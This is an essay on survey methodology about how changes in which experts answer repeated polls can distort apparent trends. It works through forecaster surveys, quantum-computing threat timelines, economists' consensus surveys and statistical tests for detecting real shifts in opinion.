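The average of a repeated poll can move even if no expert changes their mind, because the people who respond can change between waves. Engelberg and colleagues illustrate this with four forecasters of next year's inflation. A and B expect 4%, and C and D expect 2%. A and C are less sure than B and D: the middle half of their probability distributions spans two percentage points, rather than one. The four forecasts average 3%, with an average spread of 1.5 points. In the next quarter, nobody's views have changed, but D doesn't reply. The average forecast rises to 3.3% and the average spread to 1.7 points, so forecasters seem to have become more worried about inflation and less certain. If A had been missing instead, the averages would have fallen to 2.7% and 1.3 points, and forecasters would have seemed less worried and more certain.

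In February 2008 the Philadelphia Fed announced that the outlook for US growth was much weaker than three months earlier. Its 50 forecasters expected the economy to grow at an annual rate of 0.7% in the current quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. But only 42 of the previous survey's 48 forecasters had answered again, and eight others had joined them, which the Fed did not mention. It has sometimes reported the effect of such changes. Early in 2007 it told readers that new members expected lower inflation than existing ones, and that this had helped to lower the consensus forecast.

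Turnover in that quarter was, if anything, below average. Between 1992 and 2006, about 34 people answered the Survey of Professional Forecasters in a typical quarter. A year later, about nine of them did not answer and about ten others did. A comparison across a year therefore involved 43 or 44 people, only about 25 of whom had answered both times. Many absences were temporary, since a member who skipped one survey had an even chance of answering the next. In 2004 the Fed's staff considered forming an experimental panel of forecasters who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, but no forecaster had done so.

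Other polls have similar turnover. In a survey of small and medium-sized firms by the CBI, a British business organisation, only 26% of the firms that answered at least one of three waves in 2009 answered all three. Nobody can measure turnover in a survey of finance executives by Duke University and *CFO Magazine*, because respondents are anonymous even to the organisers.

Forecasters differ persistently, especially in how uncertain they are, so replacing one with another can cause a lasting shift in survey results as well as noise. Turnover should therefore distort trends in certainty more than trends in the forecast itself, and Engelberg and colleagues found that it did. They calculated the yearly change in the median twice, once for everyone and once for those who had answered both surveys. For the inflation forecast, the two series were almost identical. For uncertainty, they sometimes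 moved in opposite directions. In 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, median uncertainty fell among people who had answered both times but rose among all respondents. Changes in who answered therefore matter particularly when judging whether experts are growing surer of a danger.

### Splitting the change into its parts

Stayers are the experts who answer both of two waves, joiners answer only the later one, and leavers only the earlier one. With these groups, an organiser can split any change in the mean exactly:

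change in mean = stayers' change + joiners' share × (joiners' mean − stayers' later mean) − leavers' share × (leavers' mean − stayers' earlier mean)

Joiners are counted as a share of the later wave, and leavers as a share of the earlier one. If *j* is the joiners' share, the later average is (1 − *j*) times the stayers' mean plus *j* times the joiners' mean, which equals the stayers' mean plus *j* times the amount by which the joiners' mean exceeds it. The earlier average has the same form, with leavers in place of joiners, and subtracting it from the later average gives the formula. The joiner and leaver terms together make up the composition effect, the part of the change that comes from who answered.

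Suppose 40 experts in a poll put the chance of some event at 20% on average. Thirty of them answer again in the second wave, and the average among these stayers rises from 22% to 23%. The ten leavers had averaged 14%. The organiser has also recruited 50 joiners, who average 35%. The average of all 80 people in the second wave is 30.5%, a rise of 10.5 points.

| | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
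| Stayers' change | 23 − 22 | 1.0 |
| Joiners | 50/80 × (35 − 23) | 7.5 |
| Leavers | −10/40 × (14 − 22) | 2.0 |
| Total | | 10.5 |

A headline could truthfully report that the experts' average estimate has risen by half, even though the average among those who answered both polls has moved by only one point. Both joiners and leavers contribute to the rise, since losing people with low estimates raises the average.

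The same formula works for the share of experts who warn, if each warning counts as 1 and every other answer as 0. It doesn't work for medians, which an organiser can only compare group by group.

The formula can also help readers judge whether turnover is a plausible explanation. In the 2008 growth survey, joiners made up 16% of the later wave and leavers 12.5% of the earlier one. If we treat the published figures as means and assume that the 42 stayers did not revise their forecasts, turnover could have produced the fall of 1.5 points with, for example, leavers who were 5.3 points more optimistic than the stayers and joiners who were 5.3 points more pessimistic. The six leavers would then have expected growth of nearly 7%, and the eight joiners a contraction of nearly 4%. Professionals forecasting the current quarter seldom disagree that much, so most of the fall probably came from revised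 opinions. Engelberg and colleagues are right that nobody could tell this from the announcement alone, but the numbers of joiners and leavers would have been enough for a rough check.

Even experts who stay in the panel may change their answers partly for reasons other than a change of mind. If the question has a rolling horizon, their answers may rise because the end date has moved later, and practice in answering can also affect them. The organiser has to deal with those effects separately.

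### How newcomers and leavers differ

The size of the composition effect depends on how much joiners and leavers differ from other participants. Clements (2021) examined this in *Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?*, using the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1991 to 2014. He expects a difference partly because experienced members may understand the questionnaire better, make fewer copying errors and follow economic news more closely. People who forecast badly may also be more likely to give up forecasting.

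In an average quarter, about 39 people answered, and only 1.4 of them were answering for the first time. About the same number left for good, which Clements defines as answering none of the next eight surveys. Engelberg and colleagues count about ten people who answer but did not a year earlier, so many of those must be regular members who had skipped a survey, not new recruits. New recruits came in bursts, for instance in 1995, 1999 and 2005. If a burst came when the economy was easy to predict, the newcomers would look more skilled than they were, so Clements compared them only with others forecasting in the same quarter.

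Clements found that both joiners and leavers gave less accurate probability distributions for inflation than other members. The difference for joiners was clearer when he assumed they needed several surveys to learn. For economic growth, the accuracy of the distributions differed little, although leavers' single-number forecasts were worse. Some of these differences reflect which individuals came and went. When he allowed for lasting differences in accuracy between individuals, the leavers' inflation distributions were no longer clearly worse.

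These results concern accuracy, and a less accurate group can err in either direction. They give some reason to trust a newcomer's first probabilities less, but an organiser can't predict from them whether recruiting will raise or lower the average. Elsewhere, newcomers have differed in both directions. The Fed's new members in 2007 expected lower inflation than the existing ones, while newcomers to the New York Fed's household poll in March 2020 expected much higher inflation than experienced respondents did. An organiser therefore has to measure the gap in each wave and can't rely on one standard correction.

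Events can also cause people to drop out. Clements cites evidence that fewer forecasters answer the European Central Bank's survey when uncertainty is high, perhaps because forecasting then takes more work. If the least certain experts are the most likely to skip a survey, a poll could show certainty rising when it has fallen among the experts as a whole.

### When the joiners' higher figure is news

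In the example with 50 joiners, turnover accounts for 9.5 of the 10.5 points. There may be something to learn from the joiners, so it is worth asking why they are more worried before dismissing those 9.5 points as an artefact.

Perhaps the original panel was unrepresentative. Suppose the organiser began with people he knew and later drew the 50 joiners at random from the whole field. Their 35% is then a better estimate of what the field thinks, and the field may well have thought the same a year ago. A reader who relied on the old figure of 20% should now take the danger more seriously, but he has learned that the old figure was too low, not that the danger has grown.

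The field itself may have changed. Its new members may specialize in a technique that older members don't know well. In that case expert opinion has really shifted, even if no one has changed their mind, and the shift may reflect new knowledge. It may also reflect who chooses to enter the field. A student who thinks nobody will ever build a useful quantum computer is unlikely to spend a career trying to build one, and an investment boom can draw many optimists into a field before any new result appears.

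The average among people who joined the poll later is least informative when the organiser's recruitment favoured worried people, because the higher average then mostly reflects how they were recruited.

An organiser can often tell these cases apart by asking joiners when they began to work on the subject. Suppose 20 of the 50 joiners already qualified as experts at the first wave and 30 have entered the field since. If both groups average 35%, the original panel was probably unrepresentative, or the recruitment method favours worried people. If the 20 established experts average 23%, like the stayers, and the 30 new entrants average 43%, the difference comes from the new entrants. The organiser can also ask joiners what they would have answered a year ago and what has changed their minds. Their memories won't be perfect, but an expert who can name a result and explain why it matters has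 given a reason that others can check.

The easiest test is to invite the joiners again. In the third wave they are stayers, so the organiser can see how their answers change. If the 50 joiners stay at 35% and the original members stay at 23%, the second wave recorded a one-off difference between the two groups. If both groups rise by eight points, recruitment is a much less likely explanation for the trend.

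### Remedies and what they assume

Engelberg and colleagues prefer showing individual forecasts to averaging them. They plot each forecaster's central forecast against its uncertainty and draw an arrow from the earlier answer to the later one. Their chart for the weeks around the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows that nearly all forecasters lowered their central forecasts of that year's economic growth, but some became more certain and others less, a difference an average would have hidden. Such a chart is easy to read for a poll of 30 or 40 experts, and the organiser can draw joiners and leavers as single points.

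Many readers still want one number per wave. The remedies below would give them quite different ones for the example with 50 joiners.

| Method | Rise in the example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of all respondents | 10.5 points | Both waves represent the same population |
| Fixed sub-panel, chained changes or regression | 1 point | Other experts would have changed as much as the stayers |
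| Reweighting by employer | 3.5 points | Within each type of employer, the respondents in both waves are alike |
| Bounds, with a limit on unseen changes | −3 to 7 points | Nobody unseen changed more than the stayers who changed most |
| Bounds without any limit | −37 to 29 points | Nothing |

The simplest remedy is a fixed sub-panel of the experts who answered every wave. Its result is exact for those experts, but it can mislead readers who take them to represent everyone else. If the ten leavers in the example had become alarmed, raised their estimates from 14% to 44%, and stopped answering because they had joined companies that don't let them speak, the average of the original 40 would have risen from 20% to about 28%, but the sub-panel would still show a rise of one point. The sub-panel also shrinks with every wave, and in the Survey of Professional Forecasters it would have been empty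 after five years.

Chaining avoids the shrinkage. For each pair of neighbouring waves, the organiser calculates the average change among experts who answered both, then adds up these averages. Suppose expert A answers 10% in the first wave and 14% in the second, and expert B answers 30% in the second and 33% in the third. The raw averages are 10%, 22% and 33%, a rise of 23 points. The chained rise is 4 + 3 = 7 points. There is no fixed sub-panel in this example because nobody answered all three waves.

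A small bias in each link can add up to a large one over a long chain. Suppose that experts' first answers are four points too high and that this bias is gone by their second. If a quarter of the people in every link are answering for the second time, the chain falls by one point per wave, or ten points over ten waves, although nobody's opinion about the event has changed. The organiser can avoid this by leaving each person's first answer out of the chain, and should also compare the chain with a fixed sub-panel for as long as one is available.

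A regression with expert and wave effects uses all the answers together to estimate one number *s* for each wave and one number *b* for each expert's standing attitude. With only two waves, the change in *s* equals the stayers' change, which is one point in the example. With more waves, the regression also uses people who skipped some of them, and for experts A and B it gives the same seven points as the chain. Someone who answered only once doesn't affect the trend, because his *b* absorbs his answer.

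Several economists have used such regressions on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and one could also use them to predict what absent members would have answered. Engelberg and colleagues decline to do this because it is valid only if members join, skip and leave for reasons unrelated to their forecasts, and nobody knows whether they do. After talking to the Fed's staff, they had the impression that recruitment depended partly on whom the staff considered suitable and partly on who was willing. The staff guessed that people didn't reply because of workload and holidays. Engelberg and colleagues call conventional statistical analysis meaningless under these conditions. This seems too strict, since a regression can still usefully summarize the forecasts of the people who replied. But its margin of error won't account for the possibility that the absent people changed their forecasts differently.

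Reweighting gives some answers more weight so that each wave has the same mix of people. Suppose 32 of the 40 experts in the first wave worked at universities and averaged 17%, while eight worked at companies and averaged 32%. In the second wave, 32 of the 80 work at universities and average 20%, and 48 work at companies and average 37.5%. If the organiser gives the university experts 80% of the weight again, the second average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 37.5 = 23.5%. This removes seven points of the rise. The remaining rise of 3.5 points is still 2.5 points larger than the stayers' change, because the joiners are more worried than stayers with the same kind of employer. Reweighting can correct for differences that the organiser has recorded, such as employer, country or specialism, but not for temperament or for a group that has disappeared altogether. The 2025 quantum wave had no respondents in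 China, for example, so reweighting couldn't restore their views.

An organiser who doesn't want to guess why people joined or dropped out can calculate bounds on the change in the average. The bounds apply to one fixed group, everyone who answered at least one of the two waves. In the example this group has 90 members, with 50 earlier answers and 10 later ones missing. If each missing answer could be anything from 0 to 100%, the earlier average was between 9% and 64% and the later one between 27% and 38%. The change was therefore between a fall of 37 percentage points and a rise of 29, a range too wide to show whether the average rose or fell.

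Engelberg and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that no missing person changed more, in either direction, than the stayers who changed most. If individual stayers moved by anything from −5 to +10 points, they assume the same limits for the 60 people with a missing answer. The average change for the whole group is then at least (30 × 1 − 60 × 5) / 90 = −3 points and at most (30 × 1 + 60 × 10) / 90 = 7 points. This range is still wide, but the headline rise of 10.5 points falls outside it. Clements objects that the limits may be too tight if missing people differ systematically from stayers. When Engelberg and colleagues applied their method to medians in the inflation survey, the ordinary change in the median fell within the bounds every year. The usual comparison may therefore have been right each time, but the bounds were too wide to confirm it.

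For a small expert poll, it is sensible to publish the change in the average for all respondents beside the change for those who stayed, along with the numbers of joiners and leavers. If both averages rise by a similar amount, turnover probably didn't cause the rise. If the changes differ, as in the example, the organiser should find out more about the joiners before announcing a trend.

### The quantum series

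Mosca and Piani publish separate results for long-standing panel members, and these have changed their conclusions. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* had 37 respondents, of whom 18 had answered all five waves since 2019. Across all respondents, experts appeared to expect a code-breaking machine slightly later than they had before. The delay was smaller among the 18, particularly at long horizons, and Mosca and Piani concluded that some of the pessimism was "likely to be spurious" and due to changes in the pool.

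Some of the change was real, however. One of the 18 expected a leading type of hardware to run into a scaling problem soon and had lowered his near-term estimates. Another had deliberately given roughly the same probabilities every year since 2019, knowing that this moved his implied date back. Because the question covered a rolling period, repeating his answers meant that his forecast for any given calendar year was falling.

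The long-standing group shrank from 18 members to 13 within a year. Mosca and Piani counted 14 regulars in 2024, but one of them, Tracy Northup, is not on the 2023 list of respondents, so the published lists support only 13 who answered every wave. The five who left included researchers at Google, Baidu and the hardware maker IonQ, three of the six members whom the 2023 list connects with a company. Mosca and Piani chose the original respondents in 2019 for their authority in the field, so those who remain are mostly senior figures from an earlier stage of the technology. With only 13 members, one person moving to a neighbouring bracket can change the upper average by about three points.

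When Mosca and Piani line up the waves by calendar year, the forecasts agree better among long-standing members than among all respondents, as one would expect if turnover had caused some of the ups and downs in the overall figures. Lining up the dates removes most of the effect of the rolling horizon, and comparing only the same people removes the effect of turnover, so a reader needs both adjustments.

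The lists of names show that twenty-nine people answered in both 2023 and 2024, eight answered only in 2023 and three only in 2024. The answers below are for the ten-year question, and those for 2025 come from Ivezic's commentary on the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*.

| Chance within ten years | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 20 | 15 | 7 |
| 5% to 30% | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| About 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
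| Over 70% | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Over 95% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Over 99% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Respondents | 37 | 32 | 26 |
| Lower and upper average | 17% and 31% | 19% and 34% | 28% and 49% |

A reader who knows how many people chose each bracket in both polls, and how many joined between them, can work out the minimum number of stayers who changed their answers. Any growth in a bracket comes from joiners or from stayers who moved there from another bracket. The number of stayers who changed is therefore at least the total growth of all the brackets that grew, minus the number of joiners.

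Between 2023 and 2024, only the "about 50%" bracket grew in the ten-year answers, by one person. Three people had joined, so possibly nobody who answered both waves changed their ten-year answer. The departures could account for the rise in the upper average from 31% to 34%, especially since the number of people who gave less than 1% fell from eight to four. In the fifteen-year answers, the growing brackets gained four people in total, one more than had joined, so at least one person who answered both waves must have changed their answer. The real numbers of changed answers may be much higher than these minimums of zero and one, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out in the counts.

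How much of the fifteen-point jump in 2025 turnover could explain depends on how many people joined, which the totals don't reveal.

If six people left and nobody joined, turnover can't explain the whole rise. Turnover would have contributed most if the six who left had given the lowest answers in 2024, four of them below 1% and two below 5%. The other 26 would then have averaged about 42% in 2024, so turnover would account for about seven of the fifteen points. The later end date of the ten-year window accounts for perhaps four or five more, which leaves about three points of changed opinion. At least four of the 26 would have had to change bracket. If the six who left had instead been the most hopeful about the technology, the remaining 26 would have averaged only 21% in 2024, and their answers would have risen by 28 points.

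If several people joined, turnover could explain much more. The published counts allow ten leavers and four joiners to produce all the ten-year answers without any stayer changing bracket, which is only slightly more turnover than in the previous year. Losing eight of the lowest answers and gaining two joiners who were both certain of the machine would bring the upper average alone to 49%, but the counts rule this out because only one person in 2025 gave more than 99%.

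Turnover alone would have to be very one-sided to produce this change, though. Eight of the ten leavers would have come from the 15 people who gave less than 5% in 2024. If people left at random, the chance of losing at least eight from that group would be about 1.5%. All four joiners would also have to give about 50% or higher. Even this turnover would not explain the fifteen-year answers. One of the ten leavers would have to be someone who gave more than 95% for ten years, and therefore at least as much for fifteen. The number giving more than 70% for fifteen years would then have fallen from 11 to 10 before anyone joined. Four joiners could bring it to 14, but the 2025 wave had 15. So either more than four people joined or at least one person who stayed raised their estimate.

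A mixture of causes is more plausible than either extreme. Sceptics may have been somewhat more likely to leave, the forecast window moved forward by a year, and some experts became more hopeful after the year's results on error correction and the number of qubits needed. The organiser could find out how much this greater hopefulness contributed by comparing the 2024 and 2025 averages among experts who answered in both years, after allowing for the extra year in the window.

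The lower average for ten years rose less dramatically, by about nine points, from 19% to 28%. The departure of the six respondents with the lowest answers could account for up to four of those points. Ivezic writes that the lower average doubled from 14% to 28%, but *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gives 14% as the upper average for five years. It gives the lower average for ten years as 19%, which the individual counts confirm.

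The longer history also makes the jump look less like a sudden change of view. According to Ivezic, the waves from 2019 to 2021 gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s than the later ones did. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip of 2022 and 2023 to lower expectations after the pandemic, when investors had become more cautious and some research had paused. On this reading, part of the rise in 2025 was a return to earlier opinions. But Mosca and Piani had also attributed some of the 2023 pessimism to turnover, so changed membership may explain part of the dip, and a recovery from it would then be smaller than it appears.

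## Testing whether a shift is larger than chance

Two waves will almost never give exactly the same average, even if newcomers and leavers hold the same range of views as everyone else. Some of the respondents differ between waves, and those who answer twice don't answer identically. Before interpreting a change, an organiser needs to know how large a change these chance differences can produce.

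### How precisely two waves measure a change

Suppose the organiser draws *n* experts at random from a large field for each wave, and their answers have a standard deviation of σ. The average of each wave then has a variance of σ²/*n*. If the waves share no members, the difference between the averages has twice that variance. Stayers reduce it, because their standing attitudes largely cancel out. If *P* is the share of experts who answered both waves, and ρ is the correlation between their two answers, then

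variance of the change = 2σ²(1 − *P*ρ)/*n*

This is a special case of a formula for waves of any size from *A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys* (Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen, 2023). The table applies the special case to 50 experts per wave, a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and a correlation of 0.7.

| Share who answered both waves | Standard error | Smallest significant change | Real shift that a test would detect 80% of the time |
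|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 points | 9.8 points | 14.0 points |
| Half | 4.0 points | 7.9 points | 11.3 points |
| All | 2.7 points | 5.4 points | 7.7 points |

The third column is 1.96 standard errors, the usual 5% threshold. The last column is 2.8 standard errors, the size a real shift must be for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It is larger because chance can also shrink the measured change. If opinion really rose by 9.8 points and the waves shared no members, the test would miss the rise about half the time.

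Recruiting more strangers may help less than keeping existing members. Suppose 25 of the 50 experts return and 25 joiners replace the rest, giving a standard error of 4.0 points. Adding 50 strangers to the second wave lowers it only to 3.8, whereas persuading the 25 leavers to answer in place of the joiners lowers it to 2.7. If all 50 original members return, adding 50 strangers raises the standard error for the comparison of raw averages from 2.7 to 3.2, because the strangers' attitudes have no first-wave answers to cancel against. Adding strangers when all the original members return has this effect whenever the correlation is above 0.5.

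The organiser can avoid the loss by giving stayers more weight. *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, by Cantwell, derives the best weights for a survey in which half the sample stays. With a correlation of 0.7, stayers should get 77% of the weight in both waves, which lowers the standard error from 4.0 points, for the raw averages of all 50, to 3.4. Using only the 25 stayers gives 3.9. But the weighted change no longer equals the difference between the two published averages, and Cantwell notes that statistical agencies usually require these figures to match. The weights also assume that joiners and leavers hold the same views as stayers on average, which the organiser should check first by splitting the change by membership.

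A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. Engelberg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between forecasters' central estimates of inflation in neighbouring quarters, but they pooled many years, so part of that figure comes from everyone's expectations rising and falling together. When they ranked the forecasters within each quarter, the correlation was 0.48 after one quarter and 0.32 after a year. With a correlation of 0.32, a poll that keeps every member has a standard error of 4.1 points, no better than a poll that keeps half its members with a correlation of 0.7. Experts may answer more consistently about one distant event than about inflation. After two waves, an organiser can calculate the correlation from the members who answered both.

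In the quantum series, the standard error of a change depends heavily on how many people answered both waves. Between 2024 and 2025 the upper average for ten years rose by 15 points, and the individual answers had a standard deviation of about 36 points in both waves. If the 32 respondents in 2024 and the 26 in 2025 were all different people, the standard error would be 9.5 points and the rise would not be significant. If all 26 had also answered in 2024, with a correlation of 0.7 between their answers, the standard error would be 5.8 points and the rise would be significant. But four or five of the 15 points probably come from the later end date, and the remaining ten or eleven are less than two standard errors even if all 26 answered both waves.

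### Paired tests on stayers

An organiser who has the individual answers can test the stayers' changes directly with the sign test. Suppose that 21 stayers raise their forecasts and nine lower them. If opinion had no general tendency to rise or fall, each change would be as likely to go up as down, like a coin toss. The chance of 21 or more rises among the 30 changes would then be 2.1%, and the chance of a split at least this lopsided in either direction would be twice that, so *p* is about 0.04. The result is fragile, because if one of the 21 had lowered his forecast instead, *p* would be 0.10.

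The sign test ignores the size of each change. If the 21 experts had each gone up by one point and the nine had each gone down by 20, the test would still show a significant tendency to rise, although the average would have fallen by more than five points. A paired *t*-test takes size into account by dividing the average change by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual changes divided by the square root of the number of stayers. With few experts, though, one person who moves from 5% to 95% can dominate the result. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise that ranks the changes by size and compares the ranks of the rises with those of the falls.

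The sign test also leaves out anyone who gave the same answer twice. If 70 other stayers hadn't changed their answers, *p* would still be 0.04, but it would be misleading to report that most experts had become more worried. The organiser should publish how many stayers became more worried, how many became less worried and how many didn't change.

All these tests assume that experts change their answers independently, which is doubtful if several of them work in the same laboratory. They also assume that answers would not drift if no one had changed their mind, which is often false on a rolling horizon, where each poll has a later end date than the last. An organiser who expects the later date to add four points should subtract four from each change before running the test.

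Even strong evidence that a shift is larger than chance does not show what caused it. Engelberg and colleagues compared forecasts of 2006 US inflation made before and after Ben Bernanke's October 2005 nomination to lead the Federal Reserve. Most of the forecasters who answered both times raised their central estimate, though by very different amounts, and some became more uncertain while others became less so. The nomination might have worried them, but fuel prices had also jumped after Hurricane Katrina, and a test on the forecasts alone cannot separate the two explanations.

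A statistically significant shift in opinion is not necessarily justified. If a widely reported experiment persuaded all 30 stayers to raise their forecasts, *p* would be about two in a billion. That would not change if the experiment later turned out to be wrong, because the test only checks whether opinion moved.

### Medians, thresholds and tails

An organiser who wants to track something other than the mean, such as the median or the spread, can use a permutation test, which works for almost any summary of the stayers' answers. He swaps each stayer's two answers with a probability of one half, then recalculates the change in the summary. He does this thousands of times. If only 2% of the shuffled data sets show a change at least as large as the real one, *p* is 0.02. The test requires both answers from each person but doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution.

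A test of whether the share of experts above a warning threshold has changed counts only the experts who crossed the threshold between waves. Suppose 50 experts answer both waves and the number who warn rises from 20 to 26, or from 40% to 52%. If six experts began to warn and nobody stopped, a sign test on those six gives *p* = 0.03. If 14 began and eight stopped, *p* is 0.29, so a reader can't judge the shift from the two percentages alone.

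At least six experts must cross the threshold before this test can give a two-sided *p* below 0.05, since five crossings in the same direction give 0.06. Few polls will have that many crossings at extreme thresholds. If two of 50 experts put the chance above 90% in one wave and six of a different 50 do so in the next, the number has tripled, but *p* is 0.27. The organiser can't call such a rise a trend, but can report it and ask the experts behind it for their reasons.

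The spread of experts' probabilities can grow without any new disagreement, because the same evidence moves an expert who starts at 2% by fewer percentage points than one who starts at 10%. If both quadruple their odds, the gap between them grows from 8 to 23 points. An organiser who wants to know whether experts disagree more should therefore measure the spread in log-odds.

### Measuring agreement among economists

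A survey of American economists that began in 1976 is the longest-running test of whether a profession is coming to agree. Its organisers ask members of the American Economic Association whether they agree, agree with provisos or disagree with statements about the economy. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) compares the latest round with those of 1990, 2000 and 2011, and measures consensus in three ways.

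Their first measure is relative entropy, which runs from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when the three answers are equally common. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares giving each answer,

relative entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + *p*₃ log₂ *p*₃) / log₂ 3

On the first measure, a score of 0.80 or less counts as consensus, so a split of 70, 15 and 15% qualifies at 0.75, but 65, 20 and 15% just misses at 0.81. The second measure is a chi-square test of whether the answers differ from an even three-way split. The third requires at least 67% of answers to fall on one side, with "agree" and "agree with provisos" counted together. A statement that passes all three has "strong" consensus, and one that passes only one has "moderate" consensus.

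Of the 22 statements that appeared in all four rounds, two had strong consensus in 1990 and seven had it in the latest round. Of the 37 statements that appeared in both of the last two rounds, the number with strong consensus rose from five to eleven. Economists moved towards agreement that fiscal policy can stimulate a weak economy, that incomes should be more equal and that the government should enforce antitrust laws vigorously.

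The chi-square measure is a poor guide to agreement because it depends on how many people answer. In the latest round, economists split 35%, 35% and 30% on whether a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers. This is close to complete disagreement, yet the statement counts as having moderate consensus because more than 1,400 people took part. With the 568 respondents of 2011, the same percentages would not have met the test for consensus. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez acknowledge that the measure is very weak in a sample this large.

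With fixed cut-offs, a small change in answers can also move a statement into another class. On each of two statements about redistribution, 86% of respondents agreed, with or without provisos. One counts as strong consensus with an entropy of 0.80, while the other narrowly misses at 0.81. As a check, the online appendix, *Alternative consensus measures*, compares averages without any cut-off. Across the 37 shared statements, average entropy fell from 0.899 in 2011 to 0.844 (*p* = 0.035), and the share giving the most popular answer rose from 51% to 56% (*p* = 0.056).

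The *p*-value of 0.035 comes from a test that treats the two lists of 37 figures as unrelated, although they concern the same statements. Pairing the figures by statement makes the evidence much stronger. Entropy fell for 24 statements, rose for nine and stayed the same for four, to two decimal places. A sign test gives *p* = 0.01, and a paired *t*-test gives *p* < 0.001. Both tests still treat the statements as independent, which overstates the evidence, because an economist who comes to favour government intervention will change several answers at once.

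A rise in consensus doesn't show which way opinion moved. In 2011, 63% of respondents agreed, at least with provisos, that a large trade deficit harms the economy. In the latest round, 65% disagreed. Entropy, which falls as consensus rises, dropped from 0.97 to 0.77, so the profession had moved closer to consensus, but on the opposite answer. Organisers should always report the average response alongside the level of consensus.

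The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. *Consensus Among Economists* (Fuller and Geide-Stevenson, 2014) reported a move towards more consensus in the 2011 round. But on the 33 statements that the 2000 and 2011 rounds shared, average entropy was almost identical, at 0.896 and 0.899.

The recent rise is better supported, but the survey is anonymous, so nobody can check whether economists who answered more than once changed their answers. The organisers also moved from post to an online form, and the share of respondents working in business fell from 19.5% to 13%, so changes in who answered could explain part of the shift. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez suspect that new research changed economists' minds, but they did not test this.

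### Watching a series of many waves

With more than two waves, the organiser can fit a straight line through the averages and test its slope. Suppose he polls a fresh sample of 50 experts each year, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. Each average then has a standard error of 3.5 points. The slope has a standard error of 1.6 points a year after four waves and 0.7 after seven. He would have a good chance of detecting a steady rise of two points a year by the seventh wave, but not by the fourth.

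These figures include only the error from sampling experts. A gloomy news story in the week of the poll could affect everyone's answers, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce that effect. The organiser has to estimate such disturbances from how far the averages scatter around the line, and seven waves provide little data for that. A straight line is also a bad summary of a series that dips and recovers, as the quantum forecasts did.

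Factories use cumulative-sum charts to notice small, lasting shifts in a production process, and the same method works for polls. The organiser first expresses each wave's average as *y*, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its usual level. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives this rule for detecting a rise:

*C*(*t*) = max[0, *C*(*t* − 1) + *y*(*t*) − *k*]

The cumulative sum starts at zero. Each wave adds the number of standard deviations by which its average exceeds the usual average, minus an allowance *k*. A wave that falls short of the allowance lowers the sum, but never below zero. The organiser usually sets *k* to half the shift he wants to detect, so *k* is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. He raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit *h*, often 4 or 5. If the usual average is 20%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, a *k* of 0.5 equals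 1.75 points, so the sum rises only when a wave's average is above 21.75%.

| Wave | Average | *y* | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 24% | 1.14 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 26% | 1.71 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 27% | 2.00 | 4.36 |

With a limit of 4, the chart gives an alarm at the fifth wave, although no single average is more than two standard deviations above normal.

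Statisticians judge a chart by its average run length, which SAS, a statistical software company, defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. A common approximation, due to the statistician David Siegmund, is

average run length ≈ (*e*^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the true shift in standard deviations minus *k*, and *b* is *h* + 1.166. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, a chart for rises gives a false alarm about once in 340 waves. It takes about eight waves to flag a shift of one standard deviation and about three to flag a shift of two. A simpler chart that reacts only to single values more than three standard deviations from normal gives a false alarm about once in 370 observations, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* calculates, but it would need about 44 waves to flag a shift of one standard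 deviation.

An annual poll takes eight years to complete eight waves, which is longer than the quantum series has run. One false alarm every 340 years is also rarer than necessary. An organiser who can accept one every 20 waves can lower the limit to about 1.5 and flag the same shift in three or four waves.

Splitting the annual sample into four quarterly groups doesn't help much. Each quarterly average is based on a quarter of the people, so its standard deviation is twice as large, and the shift is only half a standard deviation. With the original settings, the chart would need about 27 quarters, or nearly seven years, to detect it. Detecting a small shift quickly requires more answers per year.

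The organiser also needs to know the usual level and standard deviation before starting. A factory can measure them on hundreds of items, but a yearly poll might need its first decade to estimate them. If the poll uses a rolling horizon, the usual level may also change over time.

Change-point models estimate when opinion shifted. The organiser tries every possible date, compares the average before it with the average after it, and picks the date with the clearest difference. Because he has searched for the largest difference, he can't test it as if he had chosen the date beforehand. Suppose there are seven waves, and the last four averages are all higher than the first three. If nothing had changed and the waves were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 35, or about 3%. But if he would have accepted any date with at least two waves on each side, the chance that at least one date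 would have all the later averages above all the earlier ones is 12%.

### Many questions and rules set in advance

A poll usually has more than one question, and testing each one raises the chance of a false positive. If a poll has 20 independent questions and opinion hasn't changed on any of them, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Poll questions are seldom independent, because an expert who raises his ten-year forecast will probably raise his fifteen-year one as well. This correlation makes it less likely that there will be any false positives, but when one occurs, related questions may produce others that are mistaken for confirmation.

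The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 questions, each test needs a *p*-value below 0.0025. In the sign test on 30 changed forecasts, at least 24 experts, rather than 21, would then have to move in the same direction.

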